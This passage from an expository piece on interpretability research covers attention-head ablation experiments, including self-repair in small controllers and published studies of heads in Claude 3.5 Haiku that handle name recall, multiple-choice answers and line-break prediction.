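When Bektursun zeroed each of the layer's 32 heads in turn, head 28 did the fourth most damage. A randomly chosen head would have a 0.125 probability of ranking that high, so this is weak evidence for the prediction. Head 5 ranked 23rd, which made it a weak control. Across the five controllers, the ratio ranged from 1.17 to 3.20, so the first result was the most extreme, although head 28 did more damage every time (p = 0.039). Within the layer, heads with higher English scores tended to do less damage, whereas they should do more if the score identified the important heads.

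Bektursun therefore claims to have found a pattern across the 192 heads, all from one model, but not a way to pick the most important head in a layer.

The experiment also provides little evidence about ablation in a complete 31-billion-parameter model. In a controller with one attention layer, no later head can make up for a missing one. The six-layer version had more ways to compensate. Zeroing all four predicted heads together raised the six-layer version's error rate on a recall task only from 0.05 to 0.07, although its error rate on the other three tasks came close to the chance level of 0.5.

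### Heads in closed models

Researchers outside a company can't perturb heads in a model whose weights are private, so the published evidence on closed models comes from the companies themselves. Chinchilla is one such model, but it dates from 2022. Anthropic has published several more recent studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024 whose size is not public.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) start from features in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Features are directions in a model's activations that a separate network has learned to pick out, and they often have a recognisable meaning. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". They chose the heads that carry most of this information and removed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys those heads read. The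 model then predicted other typical aunts' names.

They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads to get this effect, but on fewer than half as many when they held the attention of all other heads fixed. This suggests that later heads normally compensate by changing where they attend, so self-repair is probably a problem in this production model too.

Kamath and colleagues also studied a multiple-choice question, which allows a rough comparison with Chinchilla. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some heads attend to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature. The researchers tested this by weakening the feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. A head that attends to the marked answer seems to copy its letter, whereas in Chinchilla, heads that process the answer's text cause other heads to attend to its label. If so, the two models share part of the mechanism but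 distribute its steps differently across heads.

That head turned out to have a wider role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined the ordinary text on which it was most active and found no multiple-choice questions among the top examples. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and help repeat it. Another head, which earlier work had linked to measuring line width, also connects the two halves of long words and of years such as 1776. These findings show why an ablation on one task is poor evidence that a head exists for that task, but they rest on attention patterns and feature attributions, so they don't show how much the model needs either head.

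The line-width head came from research on how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found "boundary heads" that compare the number of characters so far in the current line with the width of earlier lines. One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the combined output of three heads distinguishes them. The character count is also spread across heads. Five heads in the first layer predict it with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

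Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions in the residual stream that represent the count, whichever heads had written them, instead of ablating these heads one at a time. This had a large effect only when the next token was a line break, which is good evidence that the model uses the count, but the experiment doesn't measure any single head's contribution.

The main experiments in these studies perturb features, directions or groups of heads that the researchers had already selected. No complete ranking of heads by causal effect appears to be public for Claude 3.5 Haiku or any current closed model.
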